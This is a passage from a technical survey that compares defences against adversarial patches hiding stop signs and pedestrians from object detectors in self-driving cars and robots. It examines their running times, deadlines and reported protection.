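Each copy also gets a different version of the image. AdROD divides it into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block, in an order set by the same noise that produced the weights. Each copy learns to process images shuffled in its own way. Training uses only clean photographs, so the defence doesn't depend on what a patch looks like.

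Most of the tests used SysAdv, a patch that Wang, Luo and colleagues designed to make cars run stop signs (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, 2023). Pasted digitally onto photographs of stop signs, it succeeded 70.5% of the time against copies with neither varied weights nor shuffling. Varying the weights alone reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

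### Always on, or only when something vanishes

Each of the ten copies also makes its own mistakes, so when Wu and colleagues kept every box that any copy reported, mAP on clean images fell from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD-I, the mode that runs ten copies on every frame, instead uses the variance in the copies' scores to decide which doubtful detections to keep. Suppose four copies give a hidden sign objectness scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.7, and give a shadow that looks a little like a sign 0.4, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45. Both average 0.4, but the variance is 0.09 for the sign and about 0.001 for the shadow. Scores tend to vary more for an object hidden by a patch because the patch fools only some of the copies. AdROD-I keeps all the confident detections and the ten doubtful ones with the highest variance, then merges them with the original detector's output. This brings mAP back up to 0.541.

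AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector. It tracks each object with a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a moving object's next position. If an object disappears without first shrinking as a receding object would, AdROD-II keeps predicting its position. After three missed frames, it generates extra detectors one at a time. It accepts only detections that match a predicted position, and stops once it has found every missing object. If it keeps failing, it issues a warning and turns the extra detectors off.

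This trigger should suit a moving car better than ADAV's, because a Kalman filter predicts most of the change that the car's own movement causes. A false alarm is also less harmful, because AdROD-II doesn't cover any part of the picture.

Waiting for three frames is a compromise. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, the patch succeeded in 3.3% of frames when AdROD-II reacted to the first miss, 5.8% when it waited for three and 7.9% when it waited for five. But when it reacted to the first miss, it started the extra detectors at almost every brief miss by the original detector.

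### What each mode costs

Wu and colleagues express running time as a multiple of one run of the undefended detector, which makes it easier to compare defences run on different computers. The last column of the table gives the success rate of SysAdv on photographs of stop signs. AdROD-II has no accuracy figures here because it needs video.

| Defence | Cost (detector runs) | mAP on clean images | Attack success |
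|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.562 | 72.8% |
| AdROD-II, idle | 1.03 | – | – |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 1.1 | 0.472 | 52.1% |
| AdROD-II, under attack (average) | 5.08 | – | – |
| SAC | 5.6 | 0.558 | 72.8% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 0.537 | 75.1% |
| AdROD-I | 13.1 | 0.541 | 19.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 0.557 | 65.1% |

Local Gradient Smoothing tones down areas with sharp changes in brightness. It is quick but reduces accuracy on clean images more than any other defence in the table. SAC uses a second network to outline and remove patches. It made no difference to SysAdv, although it cut the success rate of one patch on traffic lights from 44.3% to 5.7%. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly covered versions of the image. The figure for JPEG compression is high because encoding on the CPU is slow, so a better implementation might be much faster.

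Retraining the detector on patched stop signs adds no running time and reduced SysAdv's success rate to 19.0%, slightly lower than with AdROD-I. But the retrained detector still failed on more than half of the attacked cars, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD-I.

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the predecessor of the AGX Orin, the undefended detector processes 66.9 frames per second. AdROD-I manages 5.4. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 when idle and averages 13.9 under attack. (The idle mode can't really be faster than the detector alone, so the timings must vary by a few per cent.)

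### Whether it meets the deadline

Wu and colleagues state that 13.9 frames per second satisfies the 100 ms deadline. That is 72 ms per frame, so it does on average. But Lin and colleagues, whom they cite for the deadline, apply it to the slowest frames and to all the work from camera image to driving decision. By Wu and colleagues' own formula, a frame on which AdROD-II runs $k$ generated detectors costs $1.21k + 1.03$ detector runs. The average of 5.08 corresponds to between three and four detectors. With all ten,

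$$1.21 \times 10 + 1.03 = 13.1$$

which is as much as AdROD-I and takes roughly 190 ms on the Xavier. If tracking and planning need 7 ms, as in the system Lin and colleagues timed, only four generated detectors fit within the deadline.

AdROD-II runs all ten detectors if the first nine haven't found every missing object. This can happen when a patch fools most of them, but it can also happen without an attacker, because detectors sometimes report a nonexistent object for a few frames. When that object disappears, AdROD-II may search for it with all ten detectors, frame after frame, until it stops searching. As with ADAV, an attacker who can make false objects appear could cause this deliberately. AdROD-II's slowest frames take about 13 times as long as its idle ones.

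Stopping after four detectors would keep the defence under 90 ms. With this limit, AdROD-II reduced the outdoor patch's success rate from 63.5% to 7.1% on Faster R-CNN, the slower detector. Wu and colleagues don't report a result for AdROD-II with this limit on YOLO.

### Results on real roads

The outdoor test used a printed SysAdv patch on the stop sign. Its average success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. These averages probably include the first 8 metres of the approach, where the patch had no effect even without a defence. *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for an early version of AdROD, which detected the sign in 98% of frames outdoors and 92% indoors.

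The defence did much worse on footage that a third party recorded at ten frames per second from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. The camera had a wide field of view, so the sign looked smaller. The researchers made one patch for low-resolution images and one for high-resolution images.

| Patch | No defence | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| High resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

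All six figures match whole numbers of frames, out of 32 for the first patch and 29 for the second, so each figure probably comes from about three seconds of video. Although that is a small sample, AdROD-II lost the sign in a third of the frames, far above 5.8%.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Before designing SysAdv, Wang and colleagues showed that a car can miss a sign in a third of frames and still stop for it. They printed older patches, filmed the signs from 45 metres to 4 metres away, and measured how often a detector missed the signs at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. Across five combinations of patch and detector, the patches hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, yet the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The patches worked best at long distances, and the detector found the sign again before the car had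 to brake.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained SysAdv mainly for distances between the car's braking distance and the greatest distance at which the detector can recognise the sign. On average, this raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line by about 70 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against SysAdv in OpenCDA, driving software linked to the CARLA simulator. The car approached at between 20 and 40 km/h and updated its perception and controls 20 times per second. It began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. A run counted as safe if the car stopped before the line, marginal if it stopped on the line or slightly beyond it, and missed if it never responded to the sign.

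Every stop was safe without a patch, but with the patch, the undefended car got rapidly worse at stopping as its speed increased. Neither mode of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none and AdROD-II rarely missed one.

At 20 to 35 km/h, the car stopped slightly further from the line with AdROD-II than with AdROD-I. Once triggered, AdROD-II already has a location to search for the sign, while AdROD-I may have to wait until the outputs of its copies differ enough. At 40 km/h, the car stopped further from the line with AdROD-I, because AdROD-II's wait for three missed frames used up more of the braking distance.

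The stopping rule leaves AdROD-II a fairly narrow role. The car is already stopping if the detector has registered the sign in three frames close together, and AdROD-II isn't triggered if the detector has never registered the sign. It can prevent a missed stop only when the detector has registered the sign in too few frames, or in frames too far apart, to satisfy the rule.

### Stopping with slower perception

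Updating perception 20 times per second allows 50 ms per frame, but AdROD-I needs about 185 ms on the Xavier. The first set of results therefore assumes a computer nearly four times as fast. In a second set, Wu and colleagues ran perception less often, down to five times per second, while the car kept updating its controls 20 times per second using the latest perception result.

At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes had almost no missed or marginal stops at any perception rate. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed no stops even at the lowest rate, but AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops when perception ran only five to ten times per second.

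AdROD-II suffers more because it counts frames, and at a low rate each frame takes up more road. At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres per second. The distance it travels between the first missed frame and the third, when the extra detectors start, is

$$11.1 \times \frac{2}{20} = 1.1 \ \text{m} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 11.1 \times \frac{2}{5} = 4.4 \ \text{m}$$

at 20 and 5 frames per second. Hard braking from that speed takes about 9 metres, so losing another 3.3 can easily decide whether the car stops in time. The Kalman filter also gets fewer sightings from which to work out how the sign is moving. If the detector registers the sign in only one or two frames before the patch takes effect, AdROD-II may have no reliable track to lose.

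This makes the choice between the modes less obvious than it would be from their computing requirements alone. With AdROD-I, the car stopped every time at about the frame rate the Xavier can sustain. AdROD-II averages 13.9 frames per second under attack, above the range where it began to fail, but it drops to about five frames per second when it needs all ten detectors.

The test probably makes both modes look better than they would in a real car, because Wu and colleagues changed how often perception ran but describe no added delay to each result. At 40 km/h, a real car would travel another 2.1 metres during the 185 ms it takes to compute a result. Weng and Yun varied both the delay and the interval between commands in their simulations, and collisions rose sharply from 150 ms upwards.

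### Objects the detector never saw

AdROD is designed to stop only hiding attacks, not patches or projected images that make a detector report a sign that doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AdROD-II's extra detectors never start if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view and keeps hiding it, because there is no track to lose. They consider such continuous hiding difficult in practice.

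Other tests suggest it is less difficult than that. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, the SysAdv patch for YOLOv5 hid the sign in 99.7% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and 93.4% at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 4.3% at 10 to 15 metres. In the AdROD outdoor test, by contrast, the patch worked only at close range. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to brake, so by the time its detector reliably picks up a sign with the SysAdv patch, it can no longer stop before the line. In simulation, the car ran the sign every time. AdROD-II would have had little or no track to work from before the detector picked up the sign reliably.

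Patches can also work over a much wider range of distances. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues point out that attackers usually simulate a distant patch just by shrinking it. Cheng's team also simulated haze, camera blur and the camera's image processing. A person holding their 72 by 50 cm printed patch evaded YOLOv5 in 74% of images, averaged over seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, compared with 22% for a patch made without these improvements. The remaining detections may be enough to start a track, but an attacker can delay the alarm without hiding the person in every image.

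For stop signs, remembering the signs a car has already detected may provide much of AdROD-II's benefit. Most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues later tested already do this. Like AdROD-II, this memory covers signs detected before the patch took effect, but it needs no extra detectors. AdROD-II would be more useful for pedestrians, whose positions a car can't store in this way, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on stop signs.

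In tests against attackers who knew everything about AdROD-I except the random noise, the most successful patch worked 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary one. The paper reports no attack designed to avoid triggering AdROD-II.

As a fallback for objects the detector has never detected, the AdROD paper suggests running the extra detectors periodically. Running all ten on one frame in 20 would raise the average only from 1.03 to about 1.6 detector runs per frame, but that one frame would take roughly 190 ms. Running a single generated detector on every frame would avoid these long frames and take the equivalent of 2.24 detector runs per frame, or about 33 ms on the Xavier. Without a predicted position to check against, either version would need another way to tell a hidden object from a false detection, and a single generated detector would have no others to be compared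 with.

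## Faster and slower defences that do not use class activation maps

AdROD relies on extra detectors for protection. Many other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean each image before detection. Most of them look for regions with unusual contrasts or colours, so they need no class score or gradients from the network and can be used against hiding attacks. The fastest adds less than a millisecond per frame, while the slowest has taken more than 30 seconds.

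### Smoothing out strong contrasts

Neighbouring pixels tend to differ more sharply within an adversarial patch than in natural scenes. Local gradient smoothing uses this difference to choose which areas to smooth. (This gradient is a difference between pixels, so it takes no backward pass.)

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested smoothing against an attack in the CARLA simulator. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of a self-driving car and shows it patches on a rear-mounted screen. Each of the five patches makes the driving model steer at a different angle, so the attacker can lead the car to a chosen destination by switching between them. The attack succeeded on 13 of 14 routes (92.9%) without smoothing and on nine (64.3%) with it. Smoothing took 10.7 ms per frame, and the tests ran on a workstation with an RTX 3090.

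The defence protected the car even less than this modest improvement suggests. One of the five failed attacks had also failed without the defence, and in the other four the car followed 98 to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it.

Contrasts inside the patch were still 10.3 times as strong as those around it after smoothing. Sun and colleagues explain this by the way they trained the patches, which had to work against the hardest backgrounds they could generate. The settings may be a simpler explanation. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.2. If that is in pixels, as is usual, then each adjacent pixel counts only

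$$e^{-1/(2 \times 0.2^2)} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$$

times as much as the central one, and the blur leaves the image practically unchanged. A wider blur might have protected the car better for about the same time, though it would also have removed more detail from the road.

A more thorough method looks for strong contrasts at several scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, convert the image to grey and divide it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, they compute three contrasts:

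$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

These compare left with right, top with bottom, and one diagonal with the other. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a checkerboard block with $a = d = 1$ and $b = c = 0$ has contrasts of 0, 0 and 1. A faintly shaded wall with $a = c = 0.50$ and $b = d = 0.52$ has contrasts of 0.02, 0 and 0. The method combines the three contrasts into one strength, averages it over neighbouring blocks, and marks every place where the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats this on half-size and quarter-size versions of the image, and blurs everything it has marked.

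The coarser scales help with large patterns but can also erase distant people, because a pattern on a nearby person's shirt may be as large in the image as a whole person further away. The full version therefore runs the detector on four copies of the image, one untouched and three masked using one, two or three scales, and merges the boxes. The timings are for Faster R-CNN on an RTX 3080, a consumer GPU. Average precision (AP) is mAP for a single class, here people.

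| Version | Time per image | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 22.5 ms | 0.555 |
| Three scales, one detector run | 23.3 ms | 0.789 |
| Full version, four detector runs | 56.8 ms | 0.880 |

With one detector run, the method slows the detector by only 3.6% and provides most of the protection. The full version takes 2.5 times as long as the detector alone.

These results are against attackers who knew about the defence, but they also depend on how the detector was trained. All three rows use a detector that two of the researchers and a colleague had earlier trained on images with small adversarial changes to every pixel. This training adds nothing to the running time. With an ordinary detector, the full version reached an AP of only 0.588, compared with 0.370 without masking.

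Masking is meant to remove strong patterns, and the training is meant to protect against weak ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every pixel changes only slightly, the contrasts change only slightly too. To rule out a gap between the two protections, they would need the converse, that weak contrasts imply small changes to the pixels, which is false. Painting a wide area one flat colour can change its pixels a lot but create contrast only at the edges. The better evidence is that none of their three adaptive attacks brought the AP below 0.880. But patches on T-shirts, which covered more of the person, reduced it to 0.620, and one kind of adversarial clothing reduced it to 0.546.

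Road signs may be a problem, because they are designed to have strong contrasts and masking could blur their lettering. Zhang and colleagues did not test signs. Masking did not harm detection of people in clean images, but on COCO, which has 80 object classes, it lowered mAP from 0.374 to 0.349. The test images were only 416 pixels square, and a Full HD frame has 12 times as many pixels.

### PatchBlock on in-vehicle computers

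PatchBlock looks for regions whose pixels have an unusual statistical relationship to those around them. It measures this with mutual information, which is how much the values in one place reveal about the values in another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often the values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs overall. Suppose two regions are each half black and half white. If their pixels always match, $p(x,y)$ is 0.5 for each of the two matching pairs, and the mutual information is $2 \times 0.5 \times \log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. If the pixels are unrelated, the mutual information is 0.

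*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) computes this for overlapping windows 50 pixels wide. It picks out the most unusual windows with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data in two and treats any point left alone after a few splits as an outlier. It then rebuilds each of these windows from its strongest components, keeping 85 to 90% of the information. This is meant to disable the patch while leaving ordinary content recognisable.

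Comparing every window with the whole image took about 250 ms on a laptop. Comparing each window only with its neighbours took 60 ms, because the work then grows in proportion to the number of windows instead of its square. The 60 ms covers only this step, and the whole of PatchBlock takes longer, especially on NVIDIA's Jetson boards.

| Computer | Classification, 224-pixel images | Person detection, 416-pixel images |
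|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.07 s | 0.32–0.33 s |
| Jetson Orin | 0.20–0.21 s | 0.76–0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.31–0.32 s | 1.35–1.38 s |

Only the laptop's classification time is below 100 ms. Chattopadhyay and colleagues still describe PatchBlock as suitable for real-time use, because it runs on the CPU and can process two to four images together while the GPU works on earlier ones. This maintains throughput but doesn't reduce latency. On the Orin, the classifier ResNet-50 takes 61 ms by itself, but each result takes at least 270 ms when PatchBlock runs first. Collecting four frames from a camera that records 30 per second would delay the first frame by another 100 ms.

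On the Orin, Brown and colleagues' patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.6% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock raised it back to 68.0%. PatchBlock did better with a vision transformer, raising accuracy from almost zero to 78.1%, compared with 84.4% on clean images. It does not need access to the network's internals, so unlike ACAT it does not rely on over-activation, which may not occur in transformers.

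For person detection, AP rose from 0.143 to 0.929 on one set of photographs. These values match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have been very small. The paper reports no attack designed to evade PatchBlock.

### PAD and APEX

The slower defences do much more work to outline the patch exactly. PAD makes one heat map from mutual information and another from how the image compresses. It then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines the objects in an image, to turn the hot areas into precise shapes, which it paints black.

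*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, describes APEX, a defence that looks for patches only inside the detector's boxes. A hiding attack usually pushes a person's score below the detector's normal threshold but not to zero, so APEX lowers the threshold to 0.1, which brings back boxes for most of the hidden people. Within each box, it combines a mutual-information map of the blurred image with a map of abrupt edges to find the patch. The segmentation model SAM then outlines the patch, and an inpainting network fills in the area.

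In tests on YOLOv3 with Thys and colleagues' patch, APEX raised mAP from 0.385 to 0.902, compared with 0.882 for PAD and 0.489 for local gradient smoothing. APEX remained fairly effective against three adaptive attacks.

It took between 6.9 and 9.2 seconds per image on an A6000, a workstation GPU. Wang and colleagues reduced the average to 1.21 seconds per image by processing different images on eight GPUs at once. Each image still takes about seven seconds, so eight GPUs would let a car process more images but wouldn't shorten the wait for each result.

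### The same defences in a robot

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, timed PAD and APEX in a control loop, where each decision changes what the camera records next. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The patch made the arm fail every task. They compared the two defences with their own, also called RECLAIM, on RTX 4090 GPUs.

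| Defence | Average time per decision | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 ms | 0% |
| RECLAIM | 549 ms | 52.9% |
| PAD | 2,420 ms | 40.8% |
| APEX (two of the four task sets) | 6,264 ms | 47.5% |

Without a patch, the robot completed 68.8% of attempts. On the two task sets used to test all three defences, RECLAIM reached 67.5% and PAD 59.2%. APEX did worse than both, so its extra time gave no extra protection here.

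The figure for PAD comes from a version that Zhu and colleagues had sped up. The original program took 8.278 seconds to compute mutual information for the first frame. They rewrote that step to process many windows at once, which cut the time to 0.076 seconds with identical output. They estimate that the original PAD would have needed 10.6 seconds per decision, so about three quarters of that time was due to how the program was written. The rest is harder to remove, and even if computing mutual information took no time, PAD would still need more than two seconds, which is far too long for a car.

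RECLAIM looks for regions that keep attracting the model's attention, discounts those explained by the robot's own arm and gripper, and tries up to nine kinds of edit on each remaining region. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and increase the model's confidence in its next movement. It keeps the chosen edit for the next 20 steps, much as ACAT carries the patch's signature from frame to frame.

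Decisions take 549 ms on average. Most take 263 ms, but one in twenty takes 5,854 ms because RECLAIM has to test all its candidates. A car at 50 km/h would travel 81 metres during one of these slow decisions. The simulation limited the robot's number of steps, not its time, so a slow decision didn't make it fail.

Keeping an edit for 20 steps also improved the results. When Zhu and colleagues made RECLAIM choose its edit again at every step, it completed only 4.2% of attempts. But the patch stayed in the same place in the image throughout each attempt, which suits a method that keeps masking the same region. A patch that a car is approaching would shift in the image as the car moved.

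### How far reported times can be trusted

Like PAD, other defences have running times that vary depending on who measured them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* benchmarks several methods that Wang and colleagues also timed for APEX, including SAC, which uses a network to outline patches, and Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy (unpredictable pixel values).

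| Defence | Benchmark | APEX tests, A6000 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 832 ms | 30–110 ms | 10.7 ms |
| SAC | 44 ms | 90–280 ms | – |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 2.0–3.4 s | 1.1 s, with PatchBlock |
| PAD | 32.1 s | 4.2–6.1 s | 2.4 s (rewritten), in the robot |

The times for local gradient smoothing differ by a factor of 78. SAC is 19 times as fast as smoothing in the benchmark but slower than smoothing in every APEX test. Hardware and image size can explain part of this, but the PAD example shows that the program alone can make a large difference. A published time of several seconds therefore doesn't prove that a method is too slow for driving. The computation a method requires is a better guide. Smoothing needs only simple operations on pixels, which a better program can speed up, whereas PAD and APEX have to run a very large network.

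Times expressed in detector runs are easier to compare, but they don't remove the problem. SAC took as long as 5.6 detector runs in the tests by Wu and colleagues, which would be about 90 ms with a detector that takes 16 ms per run.

### Better localisation without better protection

The benchmark is the broadest comparison of these defences so far. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors, and has 94,000 images with 94 different patches. The researchers made the patches with full access to the detectors, but most of the tests use patches made without taking the defence into account. The table gives the average AP for people across all hiding attacks, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector.

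| Defence | Time per image | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.307 | – |
| SAC | 44 ms | 0.609 | 0.206 |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 0.765 | 0.558 |
| Z-Mask | 417 ms | 0.567 | 0.064 |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 0.759 | 0.469 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 832 ms | 0.716 | 0.296 |
| PAD | 32,100 ms | 0.761 | 0.410 |

NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images. It protects people slightly better than PAD on average and much better in the worst case, and it is more than 400 times faster. It takes 71 ms, not much longer than the 52 ms that Piland and colleagues measured for a single Grad-CAM map, though on different hardware.

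SAC is faster still but much less reliable. It had no effect on printed patches in the APEX tests. On Faster R-CNN at a distance of 1 metre, the attack success rate was 23.7% with and without SAC, and it made no difference with any other detector or distance either. Its training data is part of the problem. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's patches raised AP from 0.042 to 0.713 against one type of patch that wasn't in the training data. Retraining doesn't add to the running time, but it may not help against an attacker who knows about SAC, since adaptive attacks bypassed it easily in the benchmark. These attacks also weakened NutNet more than DIFFender, a slower generative defence with random processing, and left PAD largely unaffected.

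NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, located them far more accurately than any other method in the benchmark. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against it. PAD also defended better than NAPGuard against TC-EGA, a patch with a repeating texture. AP was 0.728 with PAD and 0.682 with NAPGuard, even though PAD's masks had an IoU of only 0.21 with the true patches, compared with 0.49 for NAPGuard's.

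This is less strange than it sounds, because IoU treats two very different errors alike. Take a patch that fills 100 cells. One mask covers all of it and 100 cells of background, and another covers exactly half of it and nothing else:

$$\frac{100}{100 + 100} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{50}{100} = 0.5$$

The first mask removes the patch completely, while the second may leave enough of it for the attack to work. But the first mask may do more harm if the background cells contain the pedestrian's head.

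The coarse cells of a Grad-CAM map limit its IoU, but a mask that spills over the edges of a patch can still restore the detection. A high IoU, like ACAT's on street scenes, doesn't show how many people or signs a detector would recover. A defence has to be judged by which objects the detector finds after masking and which ones the mask hides by mistake. In both the benchmark's and APEX's tests with printed patches, PAD did worse than expected because it masked parts of people's bodies.

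Accurate masks still help in some settings. In the robot tests, RECLAIM's masks had a higher IoU than PAD's (0.51 compared with 0.38), and RECLAIM completed more tasks. Removing the geometric step that separates the robot's arm from the patch lowered the IoU and the completion rate.

In the benchmark, painting the suspected patch black was generally effective, so a defence may not need inpainting, which accounts for 30% of APEX's running time.

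### Scheduling a defence that is too slow for every frame

All these defences are empirical, meaning that they have been shown to work only against the attacks they were tested on. A certified defence has a proof that no patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size, can defeat it. One example is ObjectSeeker, which needs 96.6 detector runs per frame. These would take about 1.5 seconds with a 16 ms detector. In the benchmark's test with one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 0.692, compared with 0.874 for NutNet, so the guarantee also came with lower typical performance.

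*ARES* switches to such a detector only when it detects an attack. Its design is based on mixed-criticality systems, in which one computer runs tasks of differing importance and changes how it divides its time among them when conditions become more demanding. The ARES scheduler also assigns each task a priority.

Suppose the certified detector takes 300 ms. It can't run every 100 ms, but it can run every 400 ms, using 75% of the processor's time and leaving 25% for tracking and planning. ARES would then have to check in advance that those tasks would still meet their deadlines. In tests on randomly generated sets of tasks, ARES improved schedulability, the ability to guarantee every deadline, by 40.8% to 62.9% over the baseline.

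Scheduling makes a slow detector predictable but not faster. In the example, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 5.6 metres between certified results. The certificate also applies only while the certified detector is running. If a patch hides a pedestrian without setting off the alarm, ARES keeps using the ordinary detector, so the certificate does not cover that pedestrian.
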